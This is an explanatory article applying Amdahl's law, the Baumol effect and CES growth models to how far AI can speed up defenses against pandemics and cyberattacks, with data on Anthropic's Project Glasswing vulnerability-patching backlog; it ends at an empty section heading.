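# Amdahl's Law and Baumol Effects as Limits on AI-Accelerated Defense

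## What do Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect say, and how do they apply to defense?

AI-accelerated defense is the use of large amounts of AI labor to develop and deploy protection against large-scale harm sooner. These harms include pandemics, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, so "defense" here covers vaccines and software updates as well as missiles. How much sooner the protection arrives depends on how much of the work AI can speed up and what happens to the rest. Amdahl's law, from computer design, describes the limit on how much time can be saved when only part of a job gets faster. The Baumol effect, from economics, explains why work whose productivity rises slowly becomes more expensive relative to work whose productivity rises quickly.

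### Who proposes AI-accelerated defense

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the nonprofit Forethought, sets out the proposal. They argue that AI progress brings both dangerous and protective capabilities, and that the protective ones won't necessarily come first. Speeding up the protective ones slightly could reverse the order, for instance by putting a screening system for pathogen synthesis into service before AI makes pathogens easier to design. While AI is advancing quickly, its capabilities can also rise a great deal in a few months.

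They concede that markets will build the most profitable tools quickly anyway, so speeding those up would gain perhaps weeks or months. For tools with weaker commercial incentives, they think the gain could be many months or even years. Speeding up protective tools is also attractive because a single group can usually do it alone, while delaying a dangerous tool more often takes consensus. The ways they list to speed up tools are better training data, better software around the models, a larger share of computing power, and work on barriers unrelated to AI, such as poor interfaces or institutions unready to adopt a new tool.

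The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reasons similarly in "Preparing for Launch", the foreword to its 2025 collection of project proposals, *The Launch Sequence*. IFP knows of no law of economics or computer science that makes defensive capabilities grow in step with offensive ones, so it wants public investment to put defense first. In cybersecurity, it expects defenders to be able to quickly deploy the same AI capabilities as attackers. But in parts of biosecurity, it expects defenses such as far-UVC (a form of ultraviolet light that disinfects air) to spread slowly compared with the worst pandemics, so it also wants controls on who can order synthetic DNA. It predicts that even AI-rewritten software for critical infrastructure will have to wait for government procurement.

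So the proposal's own advocates expect slow steps. Amdahl's law gives a way to work out how much those steps cost.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, defended the single fast processor against the view that real advances would come only from connecting many computers (Amdahl 1967). He noted that about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs went to "housekeeping", the management of data. This work appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. Even if everything else ran on any number of processors, the whole could run no more than five to seven times as fast.

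Amdahl gave no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state the modern version, which applies to any improvement and not only to extra processors:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. If the whole job originally takes one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p/s. The speedup is the old time divided by the new, or 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

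| Share of the job improved (p) | Improved part 10 times as fast | Improved part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the top row, where half the job is not accelerated, going from a tenfold to an infinite improvement on the other half raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2. Once the accelerated part is very fast, nearly all further gains come from accelerating more of the job. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by very nearly as much.

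Hill and Marty modeled chips on which a designer can combine resources into one powerful core, although nine times the resources yield only three times the speed. This is often worthwhile because the rest of the chip sits idle during the sequential part anyway. For a program that is 97.5 percent parallel, on a chip with 256 units of resources, the best design with one large core runs 125 times as fast as a single basic core, while the best design with equal cores runs 51 times as fast. Likewise, if AI analysts sit idle during a clinical trial, it can make sense to pay a great deal for a slightly shorter trial.

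Amdahl's formula is sound arithmetic, but the numbers people put into it can be wrong. A columnist in HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) observed that programs were achieving much larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw, probably because he greatly overestimated the sequential share. Programmers had learned to write far more parallel code. Anyone who measures the slow share of a vaccine program today and treats it as permanent could make the same mistake.

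John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories, objected to a different assumption, that the job stays the same size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three physical simulations whose sequential share was only 0.4 to 0.8 percent. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of about 110 to 200. The speedups differ because people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem in the same time, with a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel work grows with the machine, while the sequential work, such as loading the program, stays about the same. With N processors and a sequential share s′ of the running time on the parallel machine, the scaled speedup is N + (1 − N) × s′, which falls gently as s′ rises.

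Whether Amdahl's or Gustafson's formula suits defense depends on the situation. Amdahl's fits a government in the middle of an epidemic, which has a fixed job, protecting people against one pathogen, and wants to know when it will be done. In quiet years, the same government could use faster analysis to design defenses against fifty pathogens instead of two. Gustafson's reasoning then applies only in part, because it assumes that the sequential part does not grow with the problem, and fifty vaccines need close to fifty sets of trials.

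### The Baumol effect

The Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen identified the Baumol effect in the finances of theaters and orchestras. Their 1966 book, *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, compares a car, which takes less labor to build over time, with a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which still takes its four players a total of three hours of work. The passage appears in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*.

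In an invented example, every worker earns $20 an hour, and a bicycle and a quartet performance each take three hours of labor, so each costs $60 in labor. The bicycle factory's productivity rises by 2 percent a year, and wages everywhere rise with it, because musicians would eventually leave for better-paid work if their wages didn't keep up. After 35 years, the wage has doubled to $40. The bicycle now takes an hour and a half and still costs $60, while the quartet still takes three hours and costs $120. Neither waste nor worse playing caused the increase.

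Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of a whole economy. Output per hour of labor stays constant at a in one sector and grows as b × e^(rt) in the other, where r is the constant growth rate and t is time. Wages are equal in both sectors and also grow at rate r, starting from W. The cost of a unit of output therefore rises without limit in the slow sector, as W × e^(rt)/a, and stays constant in the fast sector, at W/b.

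If buyers keep spending the same proportions of their money on the two goods, the slow sector's output shrinks toward nothing relative to the other's. Baumol's examples of goods that declined this way include fine handmade pottery and the great country house. If society instead keeps the output of the two goods in the same proportions, workers must keep moving into the slow sector until it employs nearly everyone and growth in the economy as a whole approaches zero.

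The case of constant proportions seems to fit defense better, because people threatened by a pandemic do not readily accept less protection when its price rises. Baumol listed hospitals, police and inspection services among the activities whose productivity grows slowly, and a defense may need all of them.

Baumol accepted that slow activities can improve. He wrote that the difference was one of degree, and that jet airplanes had already saved time for professors who crossed the country to lecture. By 2012, in a book quoted in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, he held that even the services that seem most immune to productivity growth have shared in it indirectly. A service can also become more expensive and still be affordable. In the bicycle example, the musicians' price rises because of the factory's success, which also makes the audience richer.

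### Time and cost

Amdahl's law concerns the time one job takes, while the Baumol effect concerns costs and where workers go across an economy over decades. Either can operate without the other. A volunteer in a vaccine trial needs some weeks to develop immunity. That wait can determine when a vaccine is ready, but it uses almost no labor, so rising wages don't make it more expensive. An inspector's pay can double while the inspection still takes one day and delays no one. Evidence that a step has become expensive therefore doesn't show that it causes delay. Growth economists connect the two ideas through the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

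The key quantity for a defense is its lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it protects people. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the steps in the military case as observation in the field, ideas, basic science, design, testing, manufacture and deployment. He expects laboratories, test ranges and factories to become the scarce inputs once intelligence is plentiful. Civilian defenses go through much the same steps, but regulators and the public play a larger role.

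| Step | What has to happen | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clinic, a sensor or a researcher picks up the threat | Physical and cognitive |
| Analyze | Someone works out how the threat operates and where to stop it | Cognitive |
| Design | Engineers or scientists specify the countermeasure | Cognitive |
| Test | They try it on real materials, machines or people | Physical |
| Approve | A regulator or a public buyer authorizes it | Legal |
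| Make | Factories produce enough of it | Physical |
| Install | Workers or users put it in place | Physical and human |
| Use | People accept it and keep using it properly | Human |

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, similarly separates thinking from things that thinking cannot speed up, such as laboratory experiments, clinical trials, shipping and regulatory approval. Liang also doubts that AI can do all the thinking without human effort. In the paper's model, a task consists of many decisions, and some fraction of them are new enough that a person must say what is wanted, check the result and correct the errors. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, even though a better AI reduces the effort per decision. Liang admits that this result mostly follows directly from the assumptions, and names conditions that would break it, such as an AI that learns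 during the task. The result is a reason to treat "free analysis" as a generous assumption, which makes it useful for estimating the most that AI could save by taking over the analysis alone.

### A defense that takes 30 months

Suppose a hypothetical device that disinfects the air in hospital wards takes 30 months to develop and put into use. Noticing the need takes one month, analysis four, design eight, testing six, approval four, manufacture three, installation three, and staff training one. Analysis and design account for 12 of the 30 months.

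Suppose AI does the analysis and the design instantly. The wards then get their device after 18 months. In Amdahl's terms, p is 40 percent and the speedup is 30/18, or about 1.7. Testing, which used to take up a fifth of the schedule, now takes up a third. If AI is instead ten times as fast as the human engineers, the device arrives after 19.2 months, so going from tenfold to infinite speed saves about five weeks.

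The figure of 18 months assumes that the other steps don't change and that each starts only when the previous one ends. If the six months of testing consisted of two three-month rounds because the first prototype failed, an AI design that passes the first time would cut the total to 15 months. If two of the four months of approval were spent drafting and reading documents, and AI takes over both tasks, the total would fall by a further two months, to 13. The steps in the table are seldom purely physical or legal, and much of the disagreement is about how much thinking they involve.

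Spending money can also shorten the schedule. If the hospital's supplier builds the device during testing, at the risk of having to scrap the stock, the three months of manufacture are no longer on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must follow one another). This cuts the schedule from 13 months to 10 without AI.

Faster design can also delay an individual project by creating a queue for testing. In the 18-month version, suppose the country has one test chamber, which holds one device at a time for six months. Because design is faster, three devices now arrive at once. The third waits a year for its turn and reaches the wards after 30 months, the same as before AI, although the hospitals end up with three devices to choose from.

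## How do growth economists argue that slow tasks limit AI, and who disagrees?

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, uses the growth of computing power to show that one plentiful input may add little to output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) estimates that he carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, Jones notes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

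### How tasks combine into output

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy around weak links. Production consists of many tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed. Within each task, machines can fully replace workers, and output is the sum of what the two produce. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. Automation in the model means that firms hand more tasks to machines as machines improve and wages rise.

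When a firm first hands a task to machines, the machines cost as much as the workers, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines get better at the task every year, while the workers hardly improved.

The outputs of the separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, then combine into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity σ is the percentage by which firms reduce their use of one task relative to another when its relative price rises by 1 percent. Firms switch readily between tasks at σ = 2 but barely change the mix at σ = 0.3.

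When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks toward zero as its output grows, while the other tasks' terms remain. Suppose σ = 1/2 and two tasks each have an output of 10. The exponent is −1, so total output is 1/(1/10 + 1/10) = 5. If the first task's output rises to 100, the total rises to 9.1. If it becomes infinite, the total is 10, because total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task.

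When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and every term adds to the total. At σ = 2, the same two tasks yield a total of 40, which rises to 173 once the first task's output reaches 100 and has no upper limit. Even at σ = 1, infinite output of one task makes the total infinite. The argument that slow tasks limit AI therefore requires that σ be below 1 and that some tasks stay slow.

### What infinite productivity is worth

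Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost equals its term in the CES sum divided by the whole sum. Infinite output makes the terms of the automated tasks vanish, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising the sum to the power σ/(σ−1) turns it back into output, which gives

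new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times its old level output reaches.

| Share of costs that machines take over (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 1/2, and by less at their preferred σ of 0.3. They then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of that goes to cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 they calculate a gain of 18 percent, although the formula gives a figure closer to 19.

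Jones published a similar estimate in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, reports that replacing all cognitive labor, which makes up 50 percent of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent for half of all inputs if σ is 0.2.

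If AI automates only software, the value of σ makes little difference to output. If it automates 95 percent of the economy, output either doubles or rises thousands of times, depending on σ. People who expect AI to automate nearly everything therefore have much more reason to argue about σ than people who expect it to automate only programming.

The formula also assumes that workers don't change tasks. In the example with two tasks and σ = 1/2, infinite output of the first task raised the total from 5 to 10. If the first task's workers move to the second and are just as good at it, they double its output to 20. This raises the total to 20, a fourfold gain instead of a twofold one. The 18 percent is thus a low estimate to the extent that displaced office workers can do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth do let workers move.

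### Amdahl's law as a special case

Amdahl's law is the same formula with σ = 1/2, where output is speed, measured in projects finished per month. A step that takes 12 months has a speed of 1/12. The times of successive steps add up, so the speed of the whole project is 1 divided by the sum of the step times, and each step time is 1 divided by that step's speed. This is the harmonic calculation that gave 1/(1/10 + 1/10) above. At σ = 1/2 the exponent σ/(1−σ) equals 1, so the gain is 1/(1 − s), where s is now a share of time instead of a share of cost.

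For the hospital air disinfector, where s is 40 percent, this gives the familiar speedup of 1.67. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives only 1.24.

The construction project gains 67 percent even though its steps physically can't substitute for one another, since no amount of extra design makes up for a missing test. It gains that much because the calendar time saved on design goes straight to the next step. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the resources saved on one task stay idle. The difference comes from whether resources move, so it doesn't show that an economy is more rigid than a construction project. Workers need training and permission to change tasks, while time saved on one step is automatically available for the next.

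As σ approaches 0, total output approaches the output of the scarcest task alone. This describes a steady stream of projects that pass through a single bottleneck. The country with a single test chamber can finish two devices a year, and faster design does not raise that number. Amdahl's speedup of 1.67 applies to one device that does not have to wait for the chamber.

### How low is σ?

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on a large literature about how easily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that argues for a mean of 0.3. Other recent estimates are higher. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) estimates about 0.4 to 0.5.

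Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ. σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another when the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed. The estimates also count it as substitution when firms respond to higher wages by handing more tasks to machines.

Their other evidence is that the share of US private business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent. The price of computing has dropped dramatically, while the amount in use has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the growth in use would have outweighed the fall in price, and the share would have risen.

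This fits a σ below 1 but doesn't show how far below. The same share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, when computers were also becoming cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines push the share down and handing more tasks to machines pushes it up, so one can't infer σ from the share without knowing how many tasks computers took over in each period.

Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each industry's essential tasks and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. This implies that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

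With these data, the authors estimate that if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. As with Amdahl's law, most of the gain came from machines taking over more of the job.

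The general conclusion is much less sensitive to σ, over a wide range, than to errors in ChatGPT's count of tasks. The loss is at least 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5. The second figure exceeds 100 percent because the calculation then implies that productivity would have fallen by at least 0.9 percent a year without better machines. This is hard to believe, so it counts somewhat against a σ as high as 0.5, if the automation rate is right. But if ChatGPT overstated that rate by a factor of two, the minimum by which machines have outpaced people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

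None of this evidence concerns vaccine trials or software updates. It comes from whole industries over decades.

### From a single gain to lasting growth

More output can pay for more research, which could make growth accelerate. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include this loop. Research produces ideas that improve machines, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, which works against the loop.

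In the slow version of their model, the gap between machine and human productivity at individual tasks grows by 3.6 percentage points a year, as it has in private business since 1950. In the fast version, it grows by 9.5 points a year throughout the economy, as it has in the computer industry.

In the slow version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as land or energy, stops it.

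Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. The model has three cases: people must always do 3 percent of tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. If some tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. This is Baumol's stagnation. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, however, income follows nearly the same path for the next 75 years whichever case holds.

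Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single quantity, which the authors call Φ. It measures how strongly ideas feed back into more ideas, and growth explodes if it is above 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement of people, and 3 percent is the initial growth of the economy. The fast version has an x of 4 percent and a Φ of about 2. The slow version has an x of 1.7 percent and a Φ of 0.95, just short of an explosion. It still leads to growth of 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition. Raising x to 2 percent would bring the approximate Φ to 1.1, enough for an explosion. The slow version is therefore a firm prediction about the next few decades only if automation keeps its historical pace, and it says very little about what happens after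 that.

These results come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which carries a warning that they may change. Jones's slides for a talk on May 1 give somewhat higher growth and rename the fast version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Peter McCluskey, who heard Jones speak and discussed the paper in July on his blog Bayesian Investor, reports 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast version and a σ of 0.2. The lower σ by itself would slow growth, and by the approximation above it would reduce Φ in the slow version to about 0.9.

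Jones thinks slower progress is no reason to relax, because AI will bring very large changes even if they take 30 years instead of five, and harms may arrive sooner than benefits.

### The case for an explosion

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Critics of Jones and Tonetti raise both kinds of disagreement.

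Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already examined the extreme case of full automation in 2019. In their task model, bottlenecks can restrain growth even when machines do most tasks. But if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, no human task remains to limit growth, and growth can explode. This is consistent with the formula above, in which the gain grows without limit for any σ as s approaches 1.

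McCluskey expects nearly full automation soon. He thinks robots will be able to do general labor as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of AI systems that learn general skills.

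His evidence for the timing is thinner than his evidence for the trend. He relies on two papers about robot dexterity and on measurements by the research organization METR, which show AI completing longer and longer software and research tasks. The extrapolation of that pace to wiring and nursing is his own, and his dispute with Jones depends largely on it. He expects weak links to remain after 2030, but he thinks they will be things like energy instead of human labor.

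McCluskey's phrase "needed for economic growth" raises a question about the CES model, in which every task is essential when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that people may keep. If people kept it forever, then in their model it would eventually slow the growth of the whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, avoids this result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) by distinguishing bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from non-essential work, without which it can. He assumes that computers will become able to do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy then automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Output ends up growing in line with computing power, even if people keep professional sport.

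Under Restrepo's distinction, a skeptic has to name a task that machines can't do and that the economy can't do without. The distinction doesn't settle questions of timing.

Tom Davidson and his coauthors (2026) make a different argument, that growth can explode while bottlenecks still exist. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarize the condition: task automation must advance fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for research that shows why this is possible. Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks, that its output on these is unlimited, and that all the people move to the remaining tasks. Total output then has a ceiling proportional to

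(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, each halving of the human share multiplies this ceiling by about 2.7. If the share keeps halving quickly enough, the ceiling rises faster than new ideas become harder to find, and people always remain a bottleneck, but a shrinking one. Jones and Tonetti's fast version behaves the same way, so they and Davidson disagree more about how fast automation will go than about the mathematics.

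Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data misses what the last three to five years have shown. Coey was responding to an earlier draft, in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040. He finds little in the model that is specific to AI, and his suggested changes include these:

- In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, a bottleneck is where the money is, so inventors have strong incentives to work on it.
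- All ideas form one stock, so the model can't represent AI research that improves AI in particular.
- AI may change how research itself works, by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments.
- Firms may be able to invest in "digital workers" who add to the slowly growing supply of human labor.
- On some bottleneck tasks, people and machines may work together, so that better machines also make the people more productive.

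The first of these matters most for anything that depends on a slow step, because it means the step's slowness isn't fixed. The share of tasks that resist automation in the historical data partly reflects how little anyone gained by automating them. But an incentive doesn't guarantee success, as with Baumol's theaters, which also had reason to cut their costs. The effect of the digital workers depends on whether they could do every task. If they could, the economy would be in the explosive case, but if they could only do work at a computer, the physical tasks would remain as slow as before. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building models with them.

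A more direct challenge is that σ is high. Barnett (2025) argued that remote work can substitute easily for other work, with an elasticity far above 1, so using AI to expand remote work could raise total output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* answers that an elasticity measured today across large groups of tasks can't show whether a bottleneck exists. For instance, remote services may have replaced many visits to shops and offices, which makes remote and other work look like good substitutes. The data would look the same even if nothing remote could replace a few physical tasks, because substitution hasn't yet gone far enough for those tasks to limit output.

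The objection should make both sides less confident, because an average σ of 0.3 for the economy doesn't show that any particular task is a bottleneck.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

A self-reinforcing loop seems most likely in AI research, because AI can help build its own successor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues test how strong this loop is. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

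Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the power required fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency affects further improvement in two ways. First, existing algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is. In every traditional industry they mention, from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone has been too weak to cause acceleration. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find more improvements.

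Each link in these paths has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result from a 1 percent change in the cause. The authors multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1. Suppose, hypothetically, that the path through existing algorithms has an elasticity of 0.5, that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.6 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows down once outside inputs stop growing.

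They apply the condition to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI capability from the research institute Epoch AI. They find that the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, so the loop can't yet sustain itself. They call this a rough calculation, note that the gain per point has been rising lately, and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold in the near future.

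Several scarce inputs could weaken the loop as it speeds up. People may have to supply the research judgment that AI lacks. Researchers also need good data, and they need computing power to run experiments and AI assistants and to train new models. The authors can't say which input will run short first.

Tadepalli, at the research organization GovAI, uses a task model with σ below 1 for AI research. He objects to models that let many weak researchers replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress consists of capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same computing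 power is spread thinly over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do still limit progress.

An explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency each to double more than once whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion follows in 49 percent of the draws. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

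He uses a σ of 0.61 for AI research, about twice Jones and Tonetti's figure for the economy. If he used their 0.3 and kept the rest of his formula unchanged, the capability figure would fall to about 1.9, still above 1. The result here depends less on σ than on the pace of efficiency gains.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop now, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends lead if they continue, so the 49 percent doesn't contradict their estimate. Tadepalli also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If either is the slow step in AI research, an explosion is less likely than he calculates.

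Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities other work requires, and the first could improve much faster than the second. They add that politics and regulation could slow deployment even if the technical conditions hold. The 18-month estimate for the hospital device already assumes instant analysis and design, so a narrow acceleration would not shorten it. An acceleration in broad abilities would help only if it shortened testing, approval, manufacture or the work on the wards.

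## What happened when AI made software flaws cheap to find?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair the world's most important software before attackers had a model as capable. Glasswing is the nearest thing so far to an experiment on AI-accelerated defense, because finding flaws became much easier within months while the workforce that checks and repairs software stayed largely the same. It has no control group, and most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. But Anthropic also publishes how many flaws have reached each stage after discovery, so outsiders can see where they get stuck.

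Flaws clearly became easier to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, says several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Other companies have similar tools. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in October. It produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each.

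### From a candidate to a patch

Most of the public numbers concern open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose upkeep often falls to volunteers. Anthropic scans these projects itself. A flaw then goes through five steps:

1. Claude flags a candidate, which is a crash or a hypothesis that some piece of code is unsafe.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is, and writes a report.
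3. The project's maintainers, the people who look after the code, receive the report privately. Anthropic sends some reports straight to them and skips the outside check.
4. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
5. Users install the new version.

One flaw that did get patched was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Claude built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

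Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that Claude had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, replied to 3,635 and patched 629 of the flaws. Anthropic doesn't count patch installations, and it warns that a released patch may not be in wide use.

### Why the backlog grows

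Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the dashboard's earlier totals to a security mailing list. The numbers in Coopersmith (2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, together with the candidate count in Anthropic's May report, are enough to calculate the average daily rates over the next 164 days.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
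| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches, so the queue of unpatched flaws grew by 18 a day. If Anthropic had stopped sending reports on November 2, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to clear the queue. Finding flaws faster does not increase the number of patches. If maintainers patched twice as fast, the queue would still grow by about 15 a day. They would have to patch between six and seven times as fast to stop it growing.

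Maintainers probably received more reports than the total shows. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell between October and November because Anthropic stopped counting the many reports that turned out to describe the same flaw as another, but maintainers still had to open those duplicates.

A count from the middle of the period suggests that patching did not speed up when discovery sped up again. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives totals of 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. These totals probably date from Anthropic's August 26 update. If so, Claude flagged about 33 candidates a day before that date and 174 a day after it, while patches went from 3.4 a day to 3.1. This matches the growth models' case of a σ close to zero. The comparison is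 a little unfair to the maintainers, who had not had long to respond to the October reports.

Anthropic calls the outside firms' review the rate-limiting step. Review does limit how fast flaws are reported, but not how fast they are patched, because maintainers are already behind and faster review would only give them more work. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings to projects without outside review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), this speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to check the findings.

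### Is the backlog as bad as it looks?

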